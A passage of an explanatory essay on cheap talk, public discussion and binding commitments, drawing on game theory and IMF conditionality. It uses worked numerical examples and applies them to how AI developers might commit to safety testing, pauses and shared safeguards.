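The kind of cost a measure imposes depends on the market, so it can change even when the technology doesn't. Suppose a classifier costs a developer 1 to run and drives away customers worth 2. If rivals have no classifiers, the developer loses 3 by adopting one alone. Now suppose banks and hospitals refuse to buy from any developer without a classifier, and their business is worth 4. Adopting one now earns the developer a net gain of 1, even if no rival follows. The competitive cost has become recoverable, and a manager who understands the figures doesn't need an outside rule to adopt the classifier.

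Customers are more likely to demand some safety measures than others. A bank has good reason to demand that a developer keep its data safe. It has less reason to pay for a classifier that stops a stranger from making a weapon, because the classifier protects everyone, including the bank's competitors. Where customers don't demand a measure, a rule can have a similar effect. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks like the one it had adopted voluntarily. A developer covered by such a law can no longer gain an advantage over its covered rivals by publishing nothing.

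As models become more capable, a measure can move in the opposite direction. Anthropic could implement its 2025 safeguards on its own, but it warns that at higher levels of capability some safeguards may be impossible without collective action. Developers might find it easiest to agree on such safeguards before they know who will be ahead when the rules start to apply. Once they know, the leader will have the most to gain by leaving the agreement.

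## What public discussion can and cannot change

Governments, unions and AI developers usually start arguing about a costly policy long before any rule binds them. Drazen and Isard identify four things policymakers can do through such discussion: teach the public how the policy works, learn what people want and can bear, show that they are unbiased, and find common ground among groups with different interests. In each case, listeners need a reason to believe what they hear, and people who expect to lose from a policy often lack one.

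### Teaching people how a policy works

People sometimes resist a policy because they are mistaken about its effects. Drazen and Isard give the example of a government that wants to stop supplying some goods and leave them to private firms. This works only if people are willing to buy from those firms. If the government keeps spending and people keep relying on it, everyone gets a payoff of 2. If it cuts back and people turn to the market, everyone gets 4. But people believe that after a cut they would get −1 by holding out for state provision and −2 by turning to the market, so they would hold out. The government foresees this and never makes the cut, which leaves everyone with 2 instead of 4. Teaching people the true payoffs is enough to solve the problem, because they would then switch for their own benefit.

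Explaining a policy wins support only if people are wrong about it and the truth is more favourable than what they believed. A Bolivian trucker who expects a subsidy cut to make diesel more expensive is right, and a clearer explanation of the cut will confirm the objection.

People also have to accept the government's account of how the economy works, which is harder than accepting a fact. In another of Drazen and Isard's examples, the government announces that the economy is overheating and people believe it, but they still oppose a spending cut because they think it would give them a payoff of −2, when it would give them 3. Drazen and Isard expect teaching people how the economy works to matter most in countries where people regard IMF programmes as bitter medicine from hostile foreigners. But people there have often formed their views from experience, and some of those views may be correct,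 in which case an honest discussion could change the government's mind instead.

### Learning what people want and can bear

Policymakers often don't know whom a policy will hurt. Drazen and Isard report that public consultation alerted Uganda's government that local graduated taxes fell relatively heavily on the poor. In Mozambique, it showed how freeing energy prices affected fishing communities and low-paid casual workers, who depended on cheap transport. A government that learns this can change the policy or compensate the people it hurts. This reduces the near-term cost, so the government doesn't have to persuade people to accept it.

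A government that already knows what people want may still need public discussion to convince them that it knows. Drazen and Isard distinguish this use of discussion, which helps to win support for a programme, from its use in designing one. People's need to be convinced may explain why they object to being left out of a decision even when the result suits them.

The government learns something only if people gain by answering honestly, as they do when everybody wants the same thing. But a union that expects to bear part of a cut has an incentive to give a low figure if the finance ministry asks how much its members can bear. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Sobel (2007), includes a model of this problem. A proposer makes an offer, a group with a veto accepts or rejects it, and only the group knows what it would settle for. The group may speak before the offer, but it can never convey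 more than two serious messages. One leads the proposer to ask for everything it wants, and the other leads it to offer a compromise. The ministry can therefore learn that it needs to compromise, but not exactly how far the union would go.

### When listeners believe a costless message

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that talk can convey information even when lying is free, but that it doesn't guarantee an efficient agreement. Some economists assume the first claim is false, and others the second. In their example, a company wants to fill either a demanding job or an easy one with an applicant called Sally, and only she knows how able she is. If she would be bored in a job that is too easy and miserable in one that is too hard, she will describe her ability truthfully and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, she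 will claim high ability either way, so the claim conveys no information.

Sally's claim in the first case is self-signalling, meaning the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. A promise must also be self-committing, meaning the speaker has an incentive to keep it once the listener believes it. Blue's announcement in the coordination game meets both conditions, but a promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma meets neither, because even a player who means to defect would make it, and the player always does better by breaking it.

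Some promises are worth keeping if they are believed, but would also be worth making if the speaker planned to break them. Farrell and Rabin discuss two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who must each choose between hunting a stag and hunting rabbits. If both hunt the stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts the stag, she gets nothing and the other gets 8. Suppose Artemis promises to hunt the stag. If Calliope believes her and does the same, Artemis does best to keep her word, because 9 is more than 8, so the promise is self-committing. But Artemis would also make the promise if she planned to hunt rabbits, because if Calliope then hunted the stag, Artemis would get 8 rather than 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise should not be believed, while Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help a good deal.

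If Calliope thinks Artemis will hunt the stag with probability *p*, she can expect 9*p* from joining her and 7 + *p* from hunting rabbits. She should join only if *p* is more than 7/8, so discussion has to raise *p* above that level.

Two AI developers might each prefer a joint pause to any other outcome but suffer badly by pausing alone. A developer that intended to pause would announce it, but so would one that hoped to get ahead while its rival stood still. Each would therefore want to be very sure that the other would pause before doing so itself. If a developer would rather race while its rival paused than join the pause, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and even believing the rival's promise would give it no reason to pause.

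### How much a biased speaker can convey

In most public debates, the speaker and the listener agree on some things and disagree on others. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this partial agreement. The model applies well to a speaker who wants more caution than the audience does.

Suppose the danger of a new AI model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the speaker, perhaps a safety researcher, knows the number. The listener chooses how tightly to restrict the model and wants the restriction to equal the danger. The speaker wants the restriction to be 0.1 higher than the danger, and the listener knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the restriction it wanted and the one it got.

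The speaker can't convey the exact number, because the speaker can allow for whatever discount the listener applies. Suppose the danger is 0.5 and the speaker wants the listener to believe it is 0.6. The speaker would say 0.6 if the listener took every figure at face value, and 0.7 if the listener subtracted 0.1 from every figure.

A vaguer message can work, however. Suppose the speaker can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". A listener who believes this does best to act at the middle of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the danger is 0.25, the speaker wants a restriction of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, and so truthfully says "below 0.3". If the danger is 0.35, the speaker wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, and truthfully says "above 0.3". At exactly 0.3 the speaker wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. The speaker would like to exaggerate a little, but the only exaggeration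 available is too large to help.

The dividing line has to be at 0.3. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derives the rule for a bias of *b*:

next dividing line = 2 × current line − previous line + 4*b*.

With two messages, the previous line is 0, the current one is *x*, and the next is 1, so 1 = 2*x* + 4*b* and *x* = ½ − 2*b*. When *b* is 0.1, *x* is 0.3. When *b* reaches 0.25, *x* falls to 0 and no low message is believable. The speaker would always send the high message, so the listener ignores it and acts at 0.5. Three messages are possible only if *b* is less than 1/12 (about 0.083), so a speaker with a bias of 0.1 cannot credibly add a "moderate danger" category.

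| Speaker's bias | Dividing lines that listeners can believe | Listener acts at | Listener's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 | 0.016 |
| **0.1** | 0.3 | 0.15 or 0.65 | 0.031 |
| **0.2** | 0.1 | 0.05 or 0.55 | 0.061 |
| **0.25 or more** | None | 0.5 | 0.083 |

The listener's doubts hurt the speaker too. At a bias of 0.1, the speaker's average loss is 0.041. If the speaker had to tell the exact truth, the listener would always act on the true number and the speaker would lose only 0.01. A persuader can therefore gain from a binding commitment to be honest.

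The model also suggests that statements deserve more attention when they go against the speaker's bias. When a speaker wants more caution than the audience does, a warning covers everything from 0.3 to 1 and a reassurance covers only 0 to 0.3, so the reassurance is more precise. For a developer that wants 0.1 less caution than its audience, the dividing line moves to 0.7. Its statement that an AI model is safe then covers everything from 0 to 0.7, while its admission that a model is dangerous covers only 0.7 to 1 and is much more informative.

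Drazen and Isard argue that a government that wants deeper budget cuts than the public does may fail to justify one exact size of cut out of many, but may succeed if it offers a choice between no change and one specific cut. By the same reasoning, a regulator might get further by proposing a particular delay than by publishing finely graded risk scores. Both approaches work only if the official's aims are close enough to the public's. If the public thinks, rightly or wrongly, that a government's aims are far from its own, it learns nothing from what the government says. This is a particular problem for measures with large near-term costs, because the people proposing them often bear little of the cost and the public bears most of it, which probably pushes their preferred policies further apart.

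According to *Cheap Talk* (2018), an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, a listener can get around the limit by consulting speakers with other biases, having a longer exchange with the expert, or going beyond talk and writing a contract with the expert.

Talk can also persuade people on a question other than the one in dispute. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to make a sale but doesn't care which one sells. Nobody would believe the seller's claim that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 in this example, and also benefits the buyer. Similarly, developers who distrust a researcher on how much safety testing they need might still believe the researcher about which of two tests is more useful. Wolitzky notes that such results may be fragile,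 because even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says.

### Showing that the proposer is unbiased

When listeners suspect a speaker's motives, the speaker can try to change what they think of those motives. Drazen and Isard illustrate this kind of distrust with a government that wants workers to limit their wage demands whether the economy is strong or weak. The government would therefore always announce that the economy is weak, and workers who understand this ignore the announcement. In a real slump they may then demand too much, which leaves both sides worse off than if the workers had shown restraint. The workers' payoff is −3 instead of 2, and the government's is −6 instead of 3.

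A government can make its public statements more believable by doing something that an insincere government would be unwilling to do. After relying heavily on the IMF for three decades, Jamaica gave up the IMF's financial support in 1996 and adopted its own programme, with tight budgets and a gradual approach to its troubled banks. In 1997 it also let the IMF publish a fairly critical assessment of its economy, and issued commentaries explaining where it disagreed. Drazen and Isard think that this built strong ownership, though they admit it is hard to judge whether Jamaica's programme was better than the IMF's. The government talked a great deal, but people probably believed it because it had turned down the IMF's loan.

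Public debate can also test whether a policy is sound. A minister who must defend a policy in public cannot easily say that it will enrich the minister's friends, and critics can attack whatever reason the minister gives instead. Sound policies should survive this criticism more often than unsound ones, so a government's willingness to debate is some evidence of good faith. This evidence is weak because some governments avoid debate out of habit.

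A government that cares about people's welfare could also prove its good faith by doing what the public asks, but this would harm people if the public is wrong about how the economy works. Drazen and Isard conclude that a government in this position has to go back to teaching the public, which succeeds only if people already trust it to some extent.

### Finding common ground

Discussion is most useful when groups would accept the same policy but don't know it. Agreement is harder to reach through discussion when each group prefers a different policy. Farrell and Rabin use the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together. One prefers the opera and the other a boxing match, but either would rather give in than go alone. If only one announces a favourite, the other goes along with it. If both announce their own favourites, they still haven't settled where to go.

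Opposing sides can keep talking, but Farrell and Rabin note that the argument may use up much of what they would gain by agreeing. They also cite Rabin's result that, with enough rounds of talk, each side can expect to do at least as well as if it had given in at the start. That offers little to a group that would have to pay 70 per cent of the new taxes if it gave in, as in Alesina and Drazen's model.

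The IMF's evaluators have compared countries that discussed reform more and less openly. Drazen and Isard report that during the 1980s Senegal missed the deadlines for about a third of the measures attached to its World Bank adjustment loans. These failures were concentrated in areas such as labour law, where interest groups were strong and the government had apparently done little to seek agreement beforehand. In Morocco, programmes had much the same design as elsewhere, but the government opened more information and policies to public discussion. The evaluators thought this helped create a consensus for reform and end the country's long reliance on IMF loans. The comparison suggests that public discussion helps, but strong opposition may have caused both the lack of discussion and the failures in Senegal, in which case more discussion might have changed little.

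### Whether discussion can change what people want

The kind of discussion considered so far changes what people know but not what they want. Supporters of deliberative democracy think this leaves out the most important effect. Jon Elster defines deliberative democracy as decision-making by discussion among free and equal citizens. Jürgen Habermas argued that such discussion transforms people's preferences instead of just adding them up. In the most hopeful version, which *Deliberation and Voting Rules* quotes from Elster, voting would be unnecessary because rational discussion "would tend to produce unanimous preferences".

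If this is right, the payoff tables in game theory are misleading, because discussion could change the payoffs. A small change might be enough. Suppose discussion made each player in the prisoner's dilemma feel bad about defecting against someone who cooperates, and this feeling reduced the payoff from doing so by two points. Defecting would then give 6 rather than 8, while cooperating would give 7, so each player would want to cooperate as long as the other did. Farrell and Rabin note that people in experiments often behave as though they had such feelings.

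Fearon makes a more modest case in *Deliberation as Discussion* (1998), where he gives six reasons why a group would discuss a decision instead of just voting on it. Drazen and Isard take from him the idea that having to justify demands in public rules out some of them, because nobody can find a respectable argument for them. This can work without changing what anyone wants. A union leader may still want to keep a subsidy but stop asking for it if the only honest argument is that the members enjoy having it.

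Drazen and Isard make a distinction that weakens the stronger claim. Two people may disagree about a policy because they want different results, or because they want the same result and disagree about how to get it. Evidence can settle the second kind of disagreement but has much less effect on the first. When evidence does settle a disagreement, it will look as though people's preferences have changed.

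Full deliberation also places demands on its participants. *Deliberative Democracy and Discursive Dilemma* lists the conditions that supporters of deliberation broadly agree on: all members have an equal say, reason from concerns they presumably share, and do so in dialogue with one another. The paper also assumes that a decision doesn't require a unanimous vote. A negotiation with a blocking group breaks several of these conditions, because the group has more power than other citizens, defends an interest they don't share, and can refuse to accept the result. Discussion may well change preferences in a citizens' meeting without changing them in talks between a ministry and a truckers' union, or between two companies that compete for the same customers.

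### What it costs to abandon a public position

The embarrassment of breaking a public promise can change what people do even if their wishes stay the same. If a player in the prisoner's dilemma lost two points of reputation for breaking a promise to cooperate, keeping it would be better whether the other player cooperated (7 points to 6) or not (4 to 3).

Even a small cost of lying can make speakers more believable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies cases between models in which nobody can lie and models in which lying is free. When lying is free, one possible outcome is always that listeners ignore what speakers say, so speakers have no reason to choose their words carefully. Sobel's notes give conditions under which a very small cost of lying rules out this outcome, as long as the speaker's bias is also small.

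Bulgaria in 1997 is Drazen and Isard's main example of a public position that held. After a banking and currency crisis brought the country close to hyperinflation, the new president held talks with the major parties, and they jointly declared that they would cooperate in carrying out the agreement with the IMF. An April election produced a new majority, but the new parliament still endorsed the programme. A party that had signed the declaration would have found it awkward to campaign against the programme. But the memory of the crisis could also explain why the programme lasted. The programme also included a currency board, an arrangement that lets a country issue money only if it holds enough foreign currency to back it, and the board would have been difficult to undo.

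The pressure to keep a publicly announced policy failed in Pakistan in 2026, when the government reversed a rise in petrol prices. The people following most closely wanted it to back down. The people who bear a policy's near-term costs are usually part of its audience, and they are unlikely to punish a government for reversing it.

Embarrassment is also a limited deterrent, so people may break a public promise if keeping it starts to cost too much. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until its safety tests are finished, and breaking the promise would cost it $50 million in lost goodwill. If each week of delay costs $20 million, the developer will wait two more weeks for the results but not three.

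Public statements might also put pressure on the enforcer. Critics often say that the IMF excuses missed targets too readily. Drazen and Isard raise the possibility that if the public discussed a programme's conditions from the start, people would be more likely to believe that the IMF would refuse to pay when a government broke them. They leave this question for further research.

### The drawbacks of public discussion

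Discussion can make a good policy harder to adopt, because interest groups that learn what they stand to lose have more reason to use their veto. Drazen and Isard accept that the public may sometimes be better off if the government makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. That works only if the groups cannot block the policy later. Where they can, as in Bolivia, the government will hear their objections eventually, and it can adjust the policy more easily before adopting it. Having to defend a selfish demand in public may also weaken a group.

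Discussion takes time, which matters most in a financial crisis. But a quick decision saves no time if the government soon has to reverse it, as happened in Pakistan. A government in a hurry could take the emergency steps at once and leave the lasting changes for discussion. Drazen and Isard doubt that there is any general rule for how much discussion is enough.

People may also say things in public that they don't mean. A programme usually changes many times before a government adopts it, so anyone who takes a public position early risks having to abandon it. Groups may therefore stay silent, or ask for more than they would in private. The embarrassment of abandoning a public position can keep a government to its promise, but it can also keep a union from accepting a compromise. Private talks let both sides make tentative offers, and the government can publish the result and its reasons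 before anything becomes final. But it can't keep everything private for long, as the complaints about Bolivia's undisclosed loan terms showed.

A government that explains how weak its finances are can make the situation worse, because investors may take their money out of the country. According to Drazen and Isard, this seems to be the main worry of the IMF board members who oppose full transparency. Drazen and Isard call the concern genuine but treat it as a reason to plan discussion carefully, not to avoid it. Silence can also alarm investors. Sobel's notes describe what happens when speakers can prove good news. Those with the best news publish it, so listeners assume that anyone who stays silent has something worse. Those with the next-best news then have a reason to publish too, and so on. A government that hides its accounts may therefore frighten investors as much as one that publishes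 bad news, provided they know that it has the figures and could prove them.

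## What makes a commitment binding

Commitments bind governments to different degrees. The embarrassment of abandoning a public position binds a government slightly, while a law or loan condition usually binds it more tightly. Two promises with the same wording can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to break.

If an AI developer promises to test its models thoroughly before releasing them, nobody can tell whether it has broken the promise, because nobody knows what counts as thorough. The promise needs a specific trigger, an event that determines when the duty applies, such as a model reaching a stated score on a stated test. Outsiders also need a way to check whether the developer complied. If only its own staff can see the test records, the developer can skip the tests and claim it ran them.

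Someone other than the developer has to judge whether it complied, because a company that judges itself can easily decide that a half-finished test was enough, especially when a rival has just released a model. But an outside judge may not be impartial either. Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs* reports that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to receive loans with looser conditions.

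The developer must also lose more by breaking the promise than it gains, and it must lose something by revising the promise too. Otherwise it can avoid a heavy penalty for a breach by rewriting its policy the day before. The developer will choose whichever way out carries the smaller loss, so that loss limits how much temptation the commitment can withstand. If the developer would lose 100 by a breach and 1 by a revision, the commitment can hold only against temptations smaller than 1.

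### Pledges, contracts, loans, laws and treaties

| Form | Who judges a breach | What a breach usually costs | What a revision takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published pledge** | The promiser, then public opinion | Embarrassment, perhaps some customers or staff | A new version of the document |
| **Contract** | A court or arbitrator | Compensation to the other party | The other party's consent |
| **Conditional finance** | The lender | The next instalment | The lender's consent |
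| **Statute** | A regulator and the courts | Fines, orders or loss of a licence | A vote in the legislature |
| **Treaty** | The other states, sometimes a tribunal | Retaliation or lost cooperation | The other states' consent, or withdrawal |

A published pledge is usually the weakest of these, but the others have no clear ranking. A contract binds firmly only if somebody would sue to enforce it. Two developers who signed a contract to delay their releases could agree to cancel it, and the public that the delay protected would usually have no say. A statute binds the companies it covers, but the legislature can repeal it. A treaty is the most solemn form, yet many let a state withdraw after giving notice, and often no court can force a state to comply.

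Conditional finance can bind tightly without much legal force. The IMF's guidelines direct staff to avoid contractual language in loan arrangements, but if a borrower misses a target, the lender can withhold hundreds of millions of dollars without first winning a lawsuit. This works only while the borrower wants the next instalment, so the lender loses this leverage once it pays the last one.

An adopter can also strengthen a weak form of commitment. For example, a developer could write its testing pledge into its contracts with customers, or deposit $50 million with a trustee who must give the money away if an outside auditor finds a breach. The wording would stay the same, but the developer could no longer release itself from the pledge.

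### The tools of conditionality

Private lenders often ask for collateral, which they can seize if the borrower doesn't repay. Khan (2001), in *IMF Conditionality and Country Ownership of Programs*, recalls that the Rothschilds wanted a mortgage on Prussia's royal estates as security for their loans in 1818. After Turkey defaulted in 1875, an 1881 agreement gave a council of bondholders' representatives control of government revenues. Countries that turn to the IMF generally have no collateral that is valuable abroad, and the IMF has no court to appeal to if they default. Khan describes the IMF's conditions as a substitute for collateral and for taking control of the borrower's affairs.

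Sri Lanka's current programme, which began in 2023, shows how the conditions work together. Before the IMF's board would complete the combined fifth and sixth reviews, the government had to set fuel and electricity prices high enough to cover costs. This was a prior action, a step a government must take before the board approves a loan or completes a review. A prior action protects the lender from a government that would take the money and then lose interest in reform, but it doesn't prevent a later reversal. A government can undo a price rise within a day, as Pakistan's did.

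Performance criteria are measurable targets on which each payment depends. The guidelines limit them to things that staff can monitor objectively and that the government can reasonably control, so a criterion might cap government debt but would not require the economy to grow by 4 per cent. Sri Lanka met all its numerical criteria for the end of 2025, according to the IMF's *Sri Lanka Fifth and Sixth Reviews Under the Extended Arrangement*. But it broke two criteria that applied throughout the period, on overdue foreign payments and import restrictions. The government asked for a waiver and for changes to some criteria. In May 2026 the board completed the reviews and made about $695 million available, according to Ada Derana's *IMF Executive Board completes Sri Lankas combined Fifth and Sixth Reviews* (2026).

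Reforms that are hard to measure, such as reorganising a state company, usually become structural benchmarks. Sri Lanka met most of these, some late. The IMF doesn't require a waiver for a missed benchmark, and the board takes it into account when it reviews the whole programme. Under the 2002 guidelines, the IMF could also make a structural reform a performance criterion, but it later abolished that option, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2018). The change made this part of conditionality less binding, since missing a structural reform no longer stops a payment by itself.

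Paying a loan in instalments lets the lender withhold money if the government stops reforming, but this keeps the reform going only if, at every stage, the remaining payments are worth more to the government than the remaining reform costs it. Suppose a loan is worth 12 to a government, and a reform costs it 2 in each of four half-years. If the lender pays all 12 at the start, the government can take the money and drop the reform. If the lender pays 3 after each half-year of reform, the government gains more than it spends each time, so it completes the reform. If the lender pays 9 after the first half-year and 1 after each of the other three, the government stops after the first payment, because each further half-year would cost it 2 and bring in only 1.

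Conditions also give the borrower some security. A government that begins a painful reform needs to know that the money will arrive if it meets the conditions, and Drazen notes that the IMF presents this assurance as one purpose of conditionality.

### Why a reforming government might want conditions

Drazen argued that a willing government may still need conditions because it may own a programme while the country does not. His 2002 model shows when conditions help such a government, assuming that the government and the IMF want the same thing.

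The government in the model wants to lower an overvalued exchange rate and remove a structural distortion, such as a monopoly. An interest group profits from both and can veto any change that leaves it worse off. The government may therefore have to strengthen the monopoly to get the group to accept a lower exchange rate. A loan can change this bargain by making a lower exchange rate more useful to the economy. But if the group doesn't care about the loan, and the government can make the group a take-it-or-leave-it offer, attaching conditions to the loan adds nothing, because the government was already getting the best deal the group would accept.

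Conditions start to matter when the group itself benefits from the loan. Suppose the group's position is worth 10 to it before the reform, the loan would add 5, and the reform would take away 3. With both the loan and the reform it has 12, and with the loan alone it has 15. If the IMF pays first, the group compares 12 with 15 and vetoes the reform. If the IMF pays only when the reform goes through, the group compares 12 with 10 and accepts. In general, conditions can make this difference when

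value of neither ≤ value of loan with reform ≤ value of loan without reform.

An unconditional loan can even make reform harder, because it makes life without reform more comfortable for the group.

Drazen also uses the model to ask how much ownership conditions require. Let *w* be the weight that the group gives to public welfare, and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to its private interest. Suppose the reform costs the group 6 privately, while public welfare rises by 3 with the loan alone and by 6 with the loan and the reform together. If the IMF lends without conditions, the reform adds only 3 to public welfare, so the group accepts it when

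3*w* ≥ 6(1 − *w*), or *w* ≥ 2/3.

If the loan depends on the reform, a veto loses both, and the group accepts when

6*w* ≥ 6(1 − *w*), or *w* ≥ 1/2.

With these numbers, conditions change the outcome only if *w* is at least 1/2 but below 2/3. A more public-spirited group would accept the reform without conditions, and a more selfish one would veto it even if that meant losing the loan. Conditions therefore work only if the people who can block a policy have some ownership of it, and they are unnecessary if those people have enough.

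Conditional lending can also strengthen the government's bargaining position. Suppose the interest group makes the offers. Normally, it could propose a weak reform that is barely better for the government than no reform, and the government would accept. But suppose the IMF will lend a large sum for one specified reform, a small sum if nothing changes, and nothing for any other policy. The government then prefers no reform to a weak one, so it will reject the group's proposal. The group foresees this and offers the reform the IMF specified, provided that reform leaves the group at least slightly better off than before. Drazen calls this effect "backbone strengthening". It works only if the group believes the IMF would refuse to lend for a weak reform.

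A chief executive who wants to delay an AI release may be in a similar position. Investors can press hard for an early launch if they know the decision is the executive's alone. They have less reason to press if an early launch would lose the company a licence or a large contract.

Drazen calls his model highly stylised. It has no time dimension and leaves out repayment risk, which is one of the usual reasons for imposing conditions. He also discusses other answers to the puzzle, including the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. A government may also accept conditions to signal that it is sincere. And when the lender can't tell how strong the domestic opposition is, it can offer a larger loan for more reform and a smaller loan for less, and learn from the government's choice.

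Drazen finds, however, that if the IMF and the government want different things, loan conditions help the IMF but leave the country worse off than an unconditional loan would.

### How large a penalty has to be

In Blue and Green's prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 7 points if both cooperate, 5 if both defect, and 8 if it alone defects. Defecting always gains a side one point, so any guaranteed penalty of more than one point for defecting makes cooperation the best choice.

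Penalties are rarely certain. If a breach comes to light with probability *p* and then costs *F*, the expected penalty is *pF*, which has to be more than 1. With a one-in-four chance of detection, *F* must exceed 4. Mistaken accusations raise it further. If an inspector also penalises one honest party in twenty, cooperating has an expected cost of *F*/20, so deterrence requires

*F*/4 − *F*/20 > 1,

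and *F* must exceed 5. Better inspection can therefore replace some of the severity of a penalty.

The penalty also has to grow with the gain from defecting. If the payoff for defecting alone rises from 8 to 20, defecting against a cooperator gains 13 points instead of one. A penalty that is sure to be imposed would then have to exceed 13 points, and one with a one-in-four chance of detection would have to exceed 52. A fine that deters a developer from skipping tests on a minor product may be too small to deter it when its next model could win most of the market. Legislators can set fines as a share of revenue, but a company can't pay more than it has.

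### When reputation is enough

Two sides that expect to meet again may not need a court. Suppose Blue and Green play the same game round after round, and each cooperates until the other defects, after which it defects for ever. Let δ be the weight that a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. A defector gains 8 − 7 = 1 now but loses 7 − 5 = 2 in every later round. Cooperation lasts if

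1 ≤ 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ).

This gives δ ≥ (8 − 7)/(8 − 5) = 1/3, so even rather impatient players can cooperate without any outside penalty.

That calculation assumes each side sees a breach immediately. If a defector can hide the breach for one extra round, it collects the extra point twice before the other side responds. δ² must then be at least 1/3, which raises the minimum weight from 0.33 to 0.58. Secrecy therefore weakens reputation as well as formal penalties.

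Reputation is most likely to fail when a breach would be most profitable. If a player who defects alone gets 20, the future must have a weight of at least (20 − 7)/(20 − 5) = 13/15, or about 0.87, to sustain cooperation. That weight depends on how likely the players are to meet again as well as on their patience. If the present round has a one-in-five chance of being the last, even a perfectly patient player can give the next round a weight of only 0.8, which isn't enough. Similarly, an AI developer that expects one model to settle who leads the industry has little reason to protect its reputation for later rounds.

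Even when two players value the future enough to make cooperation possible, they will keep defecting if each expects the other to defect. But valuing the future that much makes talk useful again, as the IMF's loan did for Blue and Green.

### Promises that take effect only if others join

An adopter that binds itself alone may only help its rival. If Blue is firmly committed to cooperating and Green is free, Green will defect. Blue's payoff is then 4, down from 5 without any commitment, and Green's rises from 5 to 8. A stricter penalty for Blue would not help, since Blue is already keeping its promise.

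A conditional commitment, a promise that takes effect only if named others act too, removes this risk. Suppose Blue signs an agreement that obliges it to cooperate only if Green signs as well. If Green refuses, both remain free to defect, and Blue gets 5 as before. If Green signs, both get 7. Blue therefore loses nothing by signing first. Once the agreement is in force, each side could still gain a point by breaking it, so there must also be a penalty of more than one point, or both sides must care enough about their reputations to comply.

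An agreement among more than two parties can include a minimum-participation clause, which binds nobody until enough of them have joined. Suppose five developers are considering a safeguard, and each adoption costs the adopter 3 and gives all five a benefit of 1. A developer that adopts it alone loses 2. If all five adopt it, each receives 5 and pays 3, a net gain of 2.

| Number who adopt | Each adopter's net gain | Each non-adopter's gain |
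|---|---|---|
| **1** | −2 | 1 |
| **3** | 0 | 3 |
| **4** | 1 | 4 |
| **5** | 2 | No non-adopters |

If the agreement requires all five, no developer can gain by staying out, because its refusal would reduce everyone's payoff to 0. If it requires only four, each would prefer to be the one that stays out, because that developer gets 4 while the others get 1. All five may then wait for the others to sign, much as the groups in Alesina and Drazen's model waited for each other to pay the new taxes. But requiring all five gives each developer a veto, so one that cares little about safety, or wants payment for its signature, can stop the agreement.

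The threshold also has to require the right parties to join. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a climate treaty, required ratification by at least 55 countries, including developed countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It came into force in 2005 without the United States, then the largest emitter in that group. An agreement among AI developers could also reach its threshold without the competitor its signatories fear most.

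### Outdated rules, waivers and literal compliance

People who write a rule years in advance will get some things wrong. Khan points out that a loan programme cannot specify what to do in every situation. A rule for AI could soon be out of date if its trigger is a test that every new model passes or that measures an ability nobody worries about any more. Binding an adopter to such a rule may be worse than letting it use its judgement.

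Khan suggests two ways to give governments more room. The lender can make a payment available whenever the government completes a reform, without setting a date, which is called a floating tranche. Or it can pay for results, such as a given level of foreign currency reserves, and let the government choose how to achieve them. But results depend partly on luck, and the figures may arrive late. The IMF also uses provisional targets while economic trends are very uncertain, and normally turns them into performance criteria when the outlook becomes clearer. These arrangements all make the commitment more flexible without letting the borrower change the terms alone or judge its own compliance.

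A lender that grants waivers too readily may leave its conditions with little effect. While preparing the 2002 guidelines, IMF staff admitted that people had interpreted earlier guidance on waivers so loosely that it had "lost much of its force". In the penalty calculation, if a judge excuses half of the detected breaches, the chance of punishment falls from one in four to one in eight, and the penalty needed rises from 4 to 8. Khan adds that borrowers know the IMF will renegotiate a programme if they fail to carry it out.

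But a system without waivers could be even less believable. If the only penalty for a small or accidental breach is to cancel the whole loan, the lender will probably ignore the breach. A waiver for bad luck does little harm to incentives, but bad luck often occurs together with reluctance, and excusing reluctance does more harm. Ukraine missed its reserves target for the end of June 2026 partly because of the war in the Middle East, but its reforms had also slowed. The IMF still released about $690 million after the government agreed to corrective steps and new dates, as Interfax-Ukraine's *IMF completes 1st review of EFF program for Ukraine* reports. In a 2005 review, the IMF found that waivers for structural criteria had not become rarer, but that governments were carrying out more of the waived measures than before, so some waivers seem to have delayed reforms without ending them.

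Precise wording makes a breach easier to prove, but the adopter can also see more easily what the commitment doesn't forbid. A government that has capped its cash spending could stay under the cap by leaving suppliers unpaid. The IMF's list of typical conditions includes a ceiling on overdue domestic bills, which makes this harder. But adding a rule for every evasion soon produces a long list, and a determined adopter may still find a gap.

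The IMF deals with this by combining narrow targets with a broad review, in which its board must be satisfied that the programme as a whole is on track. A regulator could do the same for AI. Suppose a rule requires certain tests before a model's commercial release, and a developer gives the untested model to a million people as a free trial. If the rule didn't mention trials, a fine would be hard to defend, but a regulator with review powers could still order the developer to finish the tests before continuing the trial. Such powers give the regulator more discretion, and the developer more reason to lobby, so it makes sense to keep automatic fines for clear breaches and use the review for evasions that nobody foresaw.

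## The argument that persuasion is not enough, premise by premise

A large enough penalty will keep an adopter to its promise, but this doesn't show that every costly policy needs one. Drazen and Isard think that discussion alone can't secure a programme with significant short-run costs. Their reasoning rests on four premises, though they don't list them in this form:

1. The adopter can evade the policy or undo it.
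2. Once the cost falls due, the adopter gains by not complying, even if it believes the policy is good.
3. Discussion does not remove that gain.
4. A policy lasts only if complying pays the adopter every time the policy is tested.

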